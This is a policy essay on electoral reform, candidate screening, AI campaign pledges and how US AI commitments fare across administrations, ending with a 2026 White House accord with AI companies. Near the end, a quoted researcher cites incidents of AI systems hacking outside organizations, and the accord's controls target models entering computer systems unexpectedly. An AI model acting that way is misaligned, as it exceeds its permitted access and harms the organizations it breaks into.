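Under **proportional representation**, parties win seats roughly in proportion to their votes. The Fair Representation Act, which Democrats have repeatedly introduced in Congress, would bring this to most states by having voters use ranked ballots to elect several House members from each district. In a five-seat district, a party supported by just over a sixth of the voters would be sure of a seat. Conservatives who objected to a Republican president's conduct could then elect conservatives from another party. Congress could make the change by ordinary law, because a 1967 statute, not the Constitution, requires single-member House districts.

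Proportional representation wouldn't give voters a better way to remove a president, because the presidency would still have only one winner. It could make the House harder for the president's party to control. Sweden and Poland show that it wouldn't necessarily end polarization.

**Ranked-choice voting** lets people rank candidates. If nobody has a majority, officials eliminate the last-placed candidate and transfer those ballots to each voter's next choice. A Republican could cast a protest vote by ranking an independent first and the Republican nominee second, without helping the Democrat. But ranking doesn't give small parties seats in proportion to their support. Australia has used ranked ballots for its lower house for over a century, and two large blocs have usually won most of the seats.

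The most suggestive American case is Alaska's 2022 Senate election. Senator Lisa Murkowski, a Republican, had voted to convict Donald Trump at his 2021 impeachment trial, and Trump backed a Republican challenger against her. Alaska was using a new system in which candidates of all parties ran in one primary, the top four advanced, and voters ranked them in the general election. Murkowski won. The open primary may have mattered more than the ranking, because she did not have to win a contest among Republican voters alone and she led narrowly on first choices. The victory of one popular incumbent is weak evidence for a general effect.

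**Fusion voting** allows several parties to nominate the same candidate. A small party of moderate conservatives could nominate a Democrat running against an election denier, and its supporters could vote for that Democrat on their own party's line. The separate count would show how many of the Democrat's votes came through the smaller party. New York and Connecticut have long allowed fusion, yet Democrats and Republicans still dominate both states, so fusion seems better at letting voters signal their views than at creating strong new parties.

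There is no good evidence from the United States on whether any of these reforms makes voters punish abuses of power more often. Few places have adopted them, and those that did may have been unusual to begin with.

Politicians who could change electoral rules usually owe their jobs to the existing ones, as in Hungary. In ECPS's interview *Prof. Scheppele's Three Priorities for Hungary*, Scheppele names a new electoral system as one of the country's most urgent needs. But if Tisza's share of seats matched its share of votes, it would have about 106 seats instead of 141 and would lose the supermajority it is using to dismantle Orbán's system. D-Hub treats it as an open question whether Tisza will change rules that now favor it.

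American reformers have sometimes used ballot questions to change election rules without incumbents' support. Maine's voters adopted ranked-choice voting in 2016, the legislature passed a law in 2017 that would have delayed and possibly repealed it, and voters blocked the delay the following year. But in November 2024, voters in Colorado, Idaho, Nevada and Oregon rejected statewide measures that included ranked-choice voting. No state ballot question can repeal the federal requirement for single-member districts, so proportional representation in the House needs the votes of members who won their seats under the current system.

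## What candidate screening can and cannot detect

Most strong partisans in Graham and Svolik's experiment preferred an undemocratic candidate from their own party to a democratic one from the other. They would not have faced that choice if screening had kept the undemocratic candidate off the ballot. Candidate screening is any process that keeps unsuitable people off the ballot or otherwise out of office. Parties, courts, psychologists and campaign groups could each screen candidates, but they would rely on very different evidence.

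### Party vetting

Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt, two Harvard political scientists, argue in *How Democracies Die* (2018) that the job belongs mainly to party leaders. Leaders have often worked with the contenders for years, and they can refuse someone a nomination without proving anything in court. The book lists four warning signs:

- rejecting democratic rules, or showing only a weak commitment to them
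- denying that political opponents are legitimate
- tolerating or encouraging violence
- being willing to restrict the civil liberties of opponents, including the press

All four concern what politicians say and do, so party leaders don't have to guess at anyone's motives. Leaders still have to act on what they see, even if that means helping a rival party. In a 1937 Brussels by-election, Belgium's Catholic, Liberal and Socialist parties all backed Prime Minister Paul van Zeeland against the fascist leader Léon Degrelle, who lost by about four to one.

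American party leaders largely controlled presidential nominations until 1968. That year the Democrats nominated Hubert Humphrey, who had entered no primaries, while police fought protesters outside the convention. A party commission then rewrote the rules, and since 1972 primary voters have chosen most of the delegates in both parties. The Democrats later gave their leaders back some influence as "superdelegates," who could vote for any candidate. The Republicans had no real equivalent in 2016, when Donald Trump won their nomination with few early endorsements from senior officials. Levitsky and Ziblatt judge that he had shown all four warning signs before he took office.

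Malzahn and Hall found that candidates who denied the 2020 election result faced no clear penalty in the 2022 Republican primaries. At least on this kind of evidence, primary voters have not taken over the screening that party leaders once did.

The old system had its own failures, though. Party leaders helped choose Warren Harding in 1920, and his interior secretary went to prison for taking bribes. For decades Democratic leaders worked comfortably with Southern politicians who kept Black citizens from voting. Richard Nixon, who later resigned over his abuses of power, won the Republican nomination under the old rules in both 1960 and 1968.

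Critics also object that gatekeepers exclude outsiders and protect themselves. In 2016 leaked emails showed Democratic National Committee staff favoring Hillary Clinton over Bernie Sanders, and the committee's chair resigned. Sanders was no threat to elections or courts. The staff seem to have cared about who could win and who belonged to the party, as party officials usually do. Two years later the Democrats stopped superdelegates from voting on the first ballot of a contested convention.

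Vetting also requires someone in the party who can reject a candidate. Viktor Orbán helped found Fidesz and Erdoğan helped found the party he leads, so nobody senior could reject them. Leaders who recognize that a politician is dangerous may still believe they can control him. The German conservatives who helped make Hitler chancellor in 1933 believed this about him.

### Legal bans

A court can bar a candidate even if their party supports them. Judges need proof of something the candidate has already done, so a legal ban is usually harder to misuse than a party veto, but it is much slower.

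The US Constitution has contained such a ban since 1868. Section 3 of the Fourteenth Amendment bars from office anyone who swore to support the Constitution and then engaged in insurrection. In December 2023 Colorado's supreme court ruled, by 4 votes to 3, that Trump's part in the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021 disqualified him under Section 3, so he could not appear on the state's primary ballot. The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Trump v. Anderson* (2024), without deciding whether Trump had engaged in insurrection. It held that states cannot enforce Section 3 against candidates for federal office, partly because different states might rule differently on the same candidate. Five of the nine justices also said that enforcement requires legislation from Congress.

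States can still apply the ban to their own officials. In 2022 a New Mexico judge removed Couy Griffin, a county commissioner who had joined the crowd at the Capitol. Disqualifying a president now depends on politicians or prosecutors. Had the Senate convicted Trump at his 2021 impeachment trial, it could then have barred him from office by a simple majority, but the vote to convict was 57 to 43, ten short of the required two-thirds. A criminal conviction for insurrection would also have disqualified him, but prosecutors never charged him with that crime.

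**Brazil** gives the decision to a specialized electoral court, which acted within a year of the offense. In June 2023, five of its seven judges voted to bar former president Jair Bolsonaro from office until 2030, according to DW's *Brazil* (2023). A few months before the 2022 election, he had summoned foreign ambassadors to hear baseless claims about the country's voting machines, Michigan Public (2023) reported. The Supreme Court later sentenced him to 27 years in prison for plotting a coup. In November 2026, the prosecutor general opposed his request to annul that sentence, and the case was waiting for the full court, according to Veja's *Tudo o que se sabe sobre a revisão criminal de Jair Bolsonaro* (2026).

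The ban removed one politician but left his movement in place. One son, Eduardo, became ineligible in June 2026, when a Supreme Court panel convicted him of coercion connected with the coup case (Mac Cord and Souza, *Por unanimidade, STF condena Eduardo Bolsonaro e o torna inelegível*, 2026). But another son, Flávio, ran for president that October. He led the first round with about 47 percent and lost the runoff to President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva by 51.79 percent to 48.21 (Xinhua, *Lula declares victory in Brazil's presidential runoff; Flavio Bolsonaro refuses to concede*, 2026). Flávio called it "impossible" to recognize the result and asked for its annulment. He could point to a real problem, because a last-minute decision to extend voting by two hours had led to chaos at some polling places (PBS News, *Incumbent Lula is declared winner of Brazil's election as Bolsonaro rejects results*,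 2026). Even so, he rejected the result three years after the court had banned his father for spreading distrust of elections. The ban may still have decided the presidency, since a better-known Bolsonaro might have won a race that close.

Brazil has also had a ban go wrong. In 2018 the electoral court barred Lula, who was leading the polls, because of a corruption conviction. Jair Bolsonaro won that election and made Sergio Moro, the judge who had convicted Lula, his justice minister. In 2021 the Supreme Court annulled Lula's convictions because the wrong court had tried him, and it also found that Moro had been biased.

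Lula now faces a legal challenge like the one that ended Bolsonaro's eligibility. Dall'Agnol (2026) reports in *Bolsonaro foi alvo de ação semelhante à que mira chapa Lula-Alckmin* that in November 2026 the Novo party was contesting government measures that it said had electoral appeal. A rule that can apply to both camps is fairer than one that applies only to the opposition, but it also gives the loser of every election a reason to sue.

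French voters may not know until days before their next presidential election how the courts will deal with one of the leading candidates. In March 2025 a court convicted Marine Le Pen, the longtime leader of the nationalist National Rally, of misusing European Union funds and barred her from office for five years with immediate effect. She and others had misappropriated more than 4 million euros, according to Reuters' *French Court set to rule on Le Pen's embezzlement appeal* (2026). The money went to supposed employees for jobs that did not exist (Hallam and Schumacher, *France*, 2026).

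On July 7, 2026, an appeals court upheld Le Pen's conviction but cut her ban on running for office to 45 months. According to Washington Examiner's *Marine Le Pen eligible to run for president in 2027* (2026), the court suspended 30 of those months and backdated the other 15 to March 2025, so they had run out about a week before the ruling. It also sentenced her to three years in prison, with two years suspended and one to be served under an electronic tag. Le Pen had said she would not campaign wearing a tag, but a further appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court, suspends the sentence. She declared her candidacy on the evening of the ruling.

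Some lawyers doubt that Marine Le Pen is eligible in the meantime. Didier Guérin, an honorary chamber president of the Court of Cassation, told *Le Monde* in October that she remains ineligible until that court rules. He presumably reasons that her new appeal also suspends the shorter ban, which leaves the original five-year ban in force. Her lawyers complained about Guérin to the council that oversees the judiciary, according to *Présidentielle 2027 : le débat sur l’inéligibilité de Marine Le Pen relancé* (Barbarit, 2026). In late November, Choppin de Janvry (2026) was still asking, in *Candidate… sous réserve de la météo judiciaire*, who gets to decide.

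On December 16 the Court of Cassation will consider whether to send constitutional questions from Le Pen and her co-defendants to the Constitutional Council, which would then have three months to answer. 24matins' *Le Pen face à une échéance judiciaire clé avant la présidentielle* (2026) describes her as leading the polls and says a final ruling is expected in late March or early April, shortly before the first round on April 18, 2027. If she loses her appeal before then, she may have to finish the campaign wearing an electronic tag. LCP's *Pourvoi de Marine Le Pen* notes that her allies, who wanted the courts to hurry while the first ban was in force, now want them to slow down.

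Le Pen's supporters say such bans are themselves undemocratic. Jordan Bardella, her party's president, called the trials "politically motivated," and right-wing politicians described the 2025 verdict as "an attack on democracy," according to The Connexion's *Marine Le Pen appeal decision should be given in summer 2026*. Their complaint has some merit when a ban takes effect before the appeal. If France had voted in the spring of 2026, the original sentence would have excluded a likely front-runner, and an appeals court would have shortened it a few months later. But if bans had to wait for every appeal, a candidate could win the presidency before the courts had finished and then be immune from prosecution while in office.

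Governments also ban rivals who threaten nothing but the government's hold on power. Turkish presidents must have a university degree. In March 2025 Istanbul University annulled the degree of Ekrem İmamoğlu, the city's mayor and Erdoğan's strongest rival, and police detained him the next day. Brazil's bans look more defensible, since the electoral court has barred the leading figure of each camp. Bolsonaro's offense was also an attack on an election, so it was direct evidence of how he might treat the next one. Le Pen's embezzlement is serious, but it is much weaker evidence of whether she would respect a court or spy on an opponent.

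### Testing for malevolent traits

Party vetting and legal bans depend on a person's record, and some dangerous people don't have one yet. In *Reducing Long-Term Risks from Malevolent Actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann proposed looking for dangerous personalities instead. They focus on four traits: narcissism, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people), psychopathy (callousness and a lack of remorse) and sadism. They argue that Hitler, Stalin and Mao plausibly had several of these traits, and that such people are more likely than others to seek power and to do terrible things with it. Among other measures, they want research on tests that people can't fake, perhaps using brain imaging, and ways to keep the highest scorers out of powerful positions.

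Researchers can already rate politicians on these traits from a distance. *The Peculiar Personality of Strongmen* (Nai and Toros, 2020) compared expert ratings of autocrats with ratings of other leaders who had run for office. The experts rated the autocrats as less agreeable and as higher in narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. But they knew which leaders were autocrats, and may have inferred their personalities from how they governed. A useful test would have to identify the autocrats before they took power.

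Some of these traits may also help a leader. *Fearless Dominance and the U.S. Presidency* (Lilienfeld et al., 2012) used experts' personality ratings of 42 presidents. Presidents rated higher on boldness, which often accompanies psychopathy, tended to be rated better on leadership and crisis management, while impulsive and antisocial tendencies were associated with worse conduct, such as tolerating unethical behavior by subordinates. Screening on a single overall score might therefore exclude some good presidents along with the bad ones.

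Candidates would have a strong incentive to fake their answers. *Meta-Analyses of Fakability Estimates* (Viswesvaran and Ones, 1999) combined earlier experiments and found that people told to make a good impression could improve their scores on all five of the main personality traits, typically by half a standard deviation or more. If people could lower their psychopathy scores by half a standard deviation, someone whose honest score would be higher than 95 percent of people's could score higher than only 87 percent, and so avoid a cutoff meant to catch the top 10 percent. Candidates with the self-control to plan a power grab would probably be the best at this.

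Interviews and former colleagues' accounts are harder to fake than questionnaire answers, but somebody has to interpret them. Murrie and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid more than a hundred forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders' files. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to see more risk than those who thought they were working for the defense. Party loyalties could easily have a similar effect on people who screen candidates.

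During the 1964 presidential campaign, *Fact* magazine asked psychiatrists whether the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, was psychologically fit to be president, and announced that 1,189 had said no. They had never examined him. Goldwater sued for libel and won, and the American Psychiatric Association now considers it unethical for its members to offer a professional opinion on a public figure they haven't examined.

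A compulsory test for federal candidates in the United States would almost certainly need a constitutional amendment. The Supreme Court ruled in *Powell v. McCormack* (1969) and *U.S. Term Limits v. Thornton* (1995) that neither Congress nor the states can add to the Constitution's qualifications for members of Congress, and the same reasoning probably applies to presidents. A party or newspaper could ask candidates to take a test, but anyone who expected to fail could refuse.

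### How much an imperfect test would help

Suppose someone did build a decent test. In this invented example, 50 of 1,000 candidates would abuse power and 950 would not, and the test correctly classifies 80 percent of each group.

- The test flags 40 of the 50 dangerous candidates, but also 190 of the 950 safe ones. Only 40 of the 230 people it flags, or about 17 percent, are dangerous.
- It passes the other 10 dangerous candidates and 760 safe ones. Of those 770 people, about 1.3 percent are dangerous.

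The first result is a strong argument against using the test to ban candidates. A ban would exclude nearly five safe candidates for every dangerous one, so each exclusion would probably be undeserved. The second result is more encouraging, because candidates who pass are about a quarter as likely to be dangerous as candidates in general.

Small differences in risk add up over time. If a new officeholder comes in each term and each has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous, the chance of at least one dangerous officeholder in ten terms is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. If every officeholder has passed the test, the individual risk is 1.3 percent and the ten-term risk is 1 − 0.987¹⁰, or about 12 percent.

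A second test could make the filter fairer. Suppose it is also right 80 percent of the time, examiners give it only to the 230 people who failed the first one, and they exclude only those who fail both. They would then exclude 32 dangerous candidates and 38 safe ones, a much better ratio than with the first test alone. But some dangerous candidates would get through on the second try, raising the ten-term risk from 12 percent to 18 percent. These figures also assume that the two tests make unrelated mistakes, which may be wrong because a charming liar might well pass both.

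The calculation also assumes that each winner is a random draw from the people who passed, but dangerous candidates may be unusually good at winning. It further assumes a different person every term. If each leader served two terms, there would be five draws instead of ten. The chance of at least one abuser would then be about 23 percent without the test and 6 percent with it, but each abuser would stay twice as long.

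The most doubtful assumption is that a candidate's dangerousness is fixed before the election. Some leaders may become willing to abuse power only after years of flattery, or when they face prosecution if they lose. The test can't detect these leaders in advance. If 2 percent of the officeholders who were safe on the day of the test become abusers during their term, screening cuts the ten-term risk by less than half, compared with more than two-thirds if none do.

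Dangerous candidates can also learn what the examiners look for. If, after coaching, the test flags only 30 percent of dangerous candidates and still flags 20 percent of safe ones, it barely helps. If it flags only 20 percent of dangerous candidates, it is no better than rejecting candidates at random.

| Invented scenario | Dangerous share of those who take office | Chance of at least one abuser in ten terms |
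|---|---|---|
| No screening | 5.0 percent | 40 percent |
| One test, right 80 percent of the time | 1.3 percent | 12 percent |
| Exclusion only after failing two tests | 1.9 percent | 18 percent |
| One test, but it catches only 30 percent of dangerous candidates | 4.4 percent | 36 percent |
| No screening, and 2 percent of safe officeholders change | 6.9 percent | 51 percent |
| One test, and 2 percent of safe officeholders change | 3.3 percent | 28 percent |

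Candidates' adaptation to the test probably matters more than its initial accuracy. Researchers would measure accuracy on volunteers with nothing to gain by cheating, while candidates for high office would have much to gain. The same arithmetic applies to any filter, including a party committee that relies on impressions, although nobody knows how often such committees are right.

A weak test would be a sensible way to decide which candidates to look at more closely. A flag could prompt a newspaper to interview a candidate's former staff, or a party to check old lawsuits. A safe candidate who was flagged would lose some privacy and face some embarrassment, but could still run.

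### Pledges and questionnaires on AI

Campaign groups can screen candidates without anyone's permission by asking them to answer questions or sign a promise. But this only shows what candidates are willing to say, and a candidate who plans to misuse AI can sign as easily as anyone else. Asking candidates whether they will use AI responsibly would not help tell them apart, because they would all say yes.

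A pledge can distinguish between candidates only if signing it constrains some of them more than others. Since 1986, Americans for Tax Reform has asked candidates to promise in writing to oppose tax increases, and by 2012 nearly every Republican in Congress had signed. The pledge constrains a candidate who might want to raise taxes much more than one who never intended to. It is also easy to check whether legislators keep it, because they vote in public and the group publicizes violations.

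Politicians' commitments on AI have so far mostly been easy to make or hard to enforce. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed a call by ControlAI, a campaign group, for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. Voters can infer something from this support about how those politicians might vote on a bill, but little about how a minister would use facial recognition. In April 2024, before that year's European elections, European political parties signed a code of conduct promising to label AI-generated campaign material. AI Forensics, a research group, then found dozens of unlabeled AI images in that summer's French campaigns. Outsiders could detect the breach because the promise was specific, but the code set no penalty.

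Campaign promises also may not help voters choose when rival candidates make the same ones, as in the New York primary where Alex Bores and the winner both campaigned on AI safety.

Thomson and colleagues found that governing parties keep most promises that are specific enough to check, so the wording of a pledge matters. A candidate for sheriff could promise to publish the search logs of the county's license plate readers every month. A candidate for governor could promise to list, within 100 days, every AI system that state agencies use to choose people for audits or investigations, and to report each change in those systems' thresholds. Voters could see whether the logs and the list had appeared. A promise never to use AI against political opponents would be much harder to check, because the official who broke it would control the evidence.

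Some honest candidates would refuse to sign the pledge, perhaps because publishing a threshold would help fraudsters, so a good questionnaire would let them explain. Some dishonest candidates would sign and hope that nobody followed up. The pledge would still have some value because it would give voters a public standard of the kind that Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast call a focal point. If the sheriff's logs stopped appearing in March, everyone in the county could see that the sheriff had broken a promise, without first agreeing on what counts as abuse.

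## Which AI commitments survive a change of government

A sheriff may keep a promise to publish license plate search logs, but the next sheriff can stop publishing them. Policy durability is whether a rule or commitment stays in force, and whether officials still enforce it, after the people who made it leave office. It depends on politics and on the commitment's legal form, because an official can undo some commitments with one signature, while others take years to remove.

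### What it takes to undo each kind of commitment

| Commitment | Example | What it takes to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | Safety promises that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 | A company stops keeping it |
| Executive order | President Biden's 2023 order on AI | A later president signs another order |
| Agency memo | The White House budget office's instructions on federal agencies' use of AI | The same office issues a new memo |
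| Agency rule | Limits on exports of AI chips | Usually a draft, a period for public comment, and reasons that hold up in court |
| Statute | A 2022 law that makes federal agencies list their AI systems | A majority of the House, usually 60 of 100 senators, and the president's signature |
| State law | California's 2025 law on the most powerful AI models | A vote of the state legislature, a federal law that overrides it, or a court ruling |
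| International agreement | A US-Chinese channel for handling AI incidents | Usually one government's decision to leave |

Some of these commitments are weaker than they look. Export rules are largely exempt from the usual comment period, so the Commerce Department can drop one quickly. Congress can also cancel a recently finished rule with a simple majority in each house and the president's signature, so rules from the last months of a presidency are at particular risk.

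Donald Trump took the United States out of one international agreement, the Paris climate agreement, twice without a vote in Congress. Either side could also stop answering on the channel with China. The two governments agreed to set it up only in September 2026, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

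### How often successors undo earlier work

New American presidents usually begin by revoking some of their predecessor's executive orders. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's in his first year, Barack Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Donald Trump revoked eleven of Obama's. Yet presidents have left about three-quarters of all executive orders alone.

Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, studied revocations of executive orders between 1937 and 2013 using survival analysis, the method medical researchers use to study how long patients live. Thrower explains how long an order lasts by its fixed features and the political conditions it later meets. Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 orders with a single order in 1986, about 23 percent of all the revocations in the data. His White House called the revoked orders "obsolete or inactive." Leaving out Reagan's 1986 order weakens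 Thrower's main estimates.

The 360 orders in Reagan's cleanup had counted as survivors for years after they stopped having any effect, which is a reason to distrust the reassuring three-quarters figure. Many of the remaining orders must also have no effect, or be too uncontroversial for anyone to fight over. An order on a contested subject such as AI probably has a lower-than-average chance of surviving.

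An executive order can also outlast the president who issued it by changing who has power. *Persistent Unilateral Action* models a group too weak to get what it wants from Congress. A sympathetic president helps the group with an order, the group grows stronger, and opposition softens before a less friendly president takes office. For example, an order requiring outside audits of AI models would create a profession of auditors with a reason to defend the order.

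Statutes are more durable than orders, but they are not permanent. Maltzman and Shipan (2008) observe in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* that Congress leaves some major laws untouched and rewrites others soon after passing them. They argue that a law's durability depends partly on the original bargain, in particular whether one party controlled the government when the law passed and how far the House and Senate disagreed.

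Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed 2,059 federal programs that Congress had established between 1971 and 2003. UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* reports that they found high rates of cuts, alterations and eliminations, which rose when control of Congress changed parties. Eliminations spiked in Reagan's first year. Howell said that researchers had wrongly treated enacted laws as basically immortal.

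A law can survive while losing some of its most important parts. Scheffler (2024) calls the parts lost from the Affordable Care Act, Obama's 2010 health care law, its "ghosts." Congress repealed the law's long-term care insurance program in 2013 and its tax on expensive health plans in 2019, before either had taken effect. Scheffler attributes some of the losses to tradeoffs between getting a law enacted and making it last. A sponsor who needs one more vote may accept a delayed start date, which gives opponents time to organize before anyone has benefited.

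### The odds over three terms

Suppose the presidency changes party at half of all elections, and a new president from the other party revokes a given commitment with probability 0.6. The chance of losing the commitment at any one election is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so it survives three elections with probability 0.7³, or 34 percent. If the probability of revocation is only 0.1, the chance of surviving three elections rises to 0.95³, or 86 percent.

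On these invented numbers, the second commitment looks far better, but durable commitments are also harder to make. If the first is an order that the president can sign today, and the second is a bill with a one in five chance of passing, the bill's chance of passing and then lasting three terms is 0.2 × 0.86, or 17 percent, which is half the figure for the order. A president can sign the order now and also ask Congress for the law, although legislators may feel less urgency if the order already solves the problem.

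### What became of Biden's AI policy

Joe Biden's executive order on AI, signed on October 30, 2023, gave federal agencies a long list of tasks with deadlines. It also used a Cold War law on defense production to require developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their safety tests. Nine months later, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) reported that agencies had finished on time every task due by then. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. In *Trump’s executive orders can make change*, Thrower describes Trump's first orders as an attempt to undo much of Biden's legacy.

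Revoking the order did not automatically undo the guidelines agencies had written or the hiring they had done, but three days later Trump issued a second order directing agencies to find and remove whatever conflicted with the new policy. The duty to report safety tests ended because it rested on the revoked order alone. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 to make those reports quarterly, but had not finished it when Biden left office.

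The pledges that AI companies made in 2023 had no legal force, so Trump didn't have to revoke them. Seven companies made them that July, and sixteen had joined by July 2024. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) recorded that the companies intended to keep them until regulations covered substantially the same issues. No such federal regulations have followed, so the pledges still stand on paper. But they did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them to account, as Fortune (2023) pointed out. When Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the sixteen in 2025 on public evidence that they had kept their promises, the companies averaged only a little over half of the available points.

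#### The AI Safety Institute

Biden's Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. The institute outlasted Biden's order, but in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its task. He told it to concentrate on national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American companies.

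The institute's name has since changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence," but some agencies still don't follow the order, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

The center has lost some of its independence. *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) reports that its head, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the center, an independent division of the Commerce Department,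 had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. By then the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026). The government can still test models, but voters and legislators can no longer read the results.

#### Rules for federal agencies

The rules for the government's own use of AI changed much less. In a March 2024 memo, Biden's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) required agencies to test AI systems that could affect people's rights or safety, assess their impact and keep them under human oversight. Trump's OMB replaced the memo in April 2025 but kept those requirements for what it calls high-impact AI, along with a way for people to appeal. It also kept the yearly AI inventories and the chief AI officer in each agency.

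The new memo dropped the duty to look for and reduce discrimination. Agencies also no longer have to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them, or let them opt out where practical. As a result, a person whose benefits an agency has cut may not know that a model was involved, though they can still appeal.

So much survived partly because Trump had started some of it. An order he signed in December 2020 first required the inventories. Biden left that order in place, and Congress wrote the requirement into law in 2022. Another statute, from 2020, required the budget office to give agencies guidance on AI, so Trump's officials could rewrite the memo but could not lawfully leave agencies without one. But Congress imposed the inventory duty for only five years, so it will expire around the end of 2027 unless Congress extends it.

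#### The chip export rule

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups by their access to advanced AI chips. Eighteen close allies could buy the chips freely, most other countries faced limits on quantity, and rivals such as China remained largely cut off. Companies were due to comply from May 15, 2025, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it in the meantime.

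The export rule did not outlast the memo, although its legal form alone suggested it would. The rule was new, chipmakers and several foreign governments strongly opposed it, and nobody had yet built a business around it. Biden's earlier limits on selling chips to China, which date from 2022 and had support in both parties, survived the change of government but have since loosened. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

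### Laws that survive without enforcement

Officials were told to ignore the export rule while it was still legally in force. A president can also order officials not to enforce a statute, though with less justification. In April 2024 large majorities in both parties passed a law that would ban the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously on January 17, 2025. Three days later Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he renewed the order until a group of mostly American investors took over the app's US business a year later. All three branches of government formally backed the law during that year, but the companies that faced enormous fines under it paid nothing.

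Failure to enforce a rule can cancel most of the advantage of making it hard to repeal. In the invented example, a new president from the other party repeals the more durable commitment only one time in ten. Suppose that when such a president leaves it on the books, officials stop enforcing it half the time and never resume. The probability that the commitment is still on the books and enforced after a change of party is then 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Its chance of remaining so through each term is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.725, or 38 percent over three terms, only slightly better than the 34 percent for the easily revoked order.

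A law is harder to ignore if someone outside the executive can enforce it. Congress can let individuals sue, authorize state attorneys general to enforce the law, or require a report by a fixed date so that everyone can see when it is missing. An AI testing center whose staff answer to the White House has no such protection.

### Fifteen years of net neutrality

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all lawful traffic alike, without blocking or slowing some sites or charging for faster delivery. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), whose majority usually belongs to the president's party, has voted four times to adopt, repeal or restore it, each time 3 to 2 along party lines.

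| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2010 | A Democratic majority adopts net neutrality rules |
| 2014 | A federal appeals court strikes down most of them |
| 2015 | A Democratic majority adopts stronger rules on a new legal basis |
| 2017 | A Republican majority votes to repeal them |
| 2024 | A Democratic majority restores them |
| 2025 | A federal appeals court strikes them down |

The dispute was over whether broadband was a "telecommunications service" or an "information service" under a 1996 statute. The commission can impose strict rules only on telecommunications services. Congress never settled the matter, so each new majority on the commission read the same words differently. Courts allowed this for years because they deferred to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended that deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Six months later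 the appeals court decided for itself that broadband was an information service, so a future Democratic commission probably can't bring the rules back without a new law.

An agency that tries to regulate AI under a statute older than the technology runs the same risk. Its rules might last only until the next election, or until a court decides that Congress never gave the agency the power to issue them.

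California's net neutrality law has been more durable. The state passed it in 2018, after the federal repeal. The FCC had tried to forbid such laws, but an appeals court ruled in 2019 that the agency could not impose a blanket ban on state rules for a service it said it had no authority to regulate. Another appeals court refused to block California's law in 2022, and the law remains in force although the federal rules are gone.

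After the repeal, large providers also did not begin the wholesale blocking of websites that some supporters of the rules had predicted. State laws or bad publicity may have restrained them, or they may never have wanted to block sites. Companies sometimes keep doing what a rule required after it is gone, which makes it hard to measure how much any repeal mattered.

### When the same government changes its mind

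Commitments can also appear or weaken while the same people stay in power. Trump revoked Biden's safety order on his first day back in office, but by 2026 he was arranging safety commitments of his own. That August, his administration finished a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had not released the text.

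On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI developer, xAI. The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent outside auditor to check whether the controls work, and a committee of each company's board to review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding," but Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* notes that it is not legally enforceable.

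The accord raises the possibility of turning these steps into laws and regulations "over time." Rugaber and colleagues report that companies were already taking some of the steps or had previously promised to. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that self-policing deserved so much trust, citing recent incidents in which AI systems had hacked outside organizations. On the same day, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology.

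On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). On December 3, the task force met the six companies and agreed on deadlines, which the accord had lacked. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have set minimum standards for those controls.

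The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

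The accord is more specific than the 2023 pledges about who will check the companies, and outsiders can see on January 1 which companies have named an auditor. But each company hires its own auditor and faces no penalty for ignoring a bad report. Microsoft and Amazon, which joined the 2023 pledges, are not among the six companies in the accord. A future president could end the accord in practice, without revoking it, by no longer holding the meetings.

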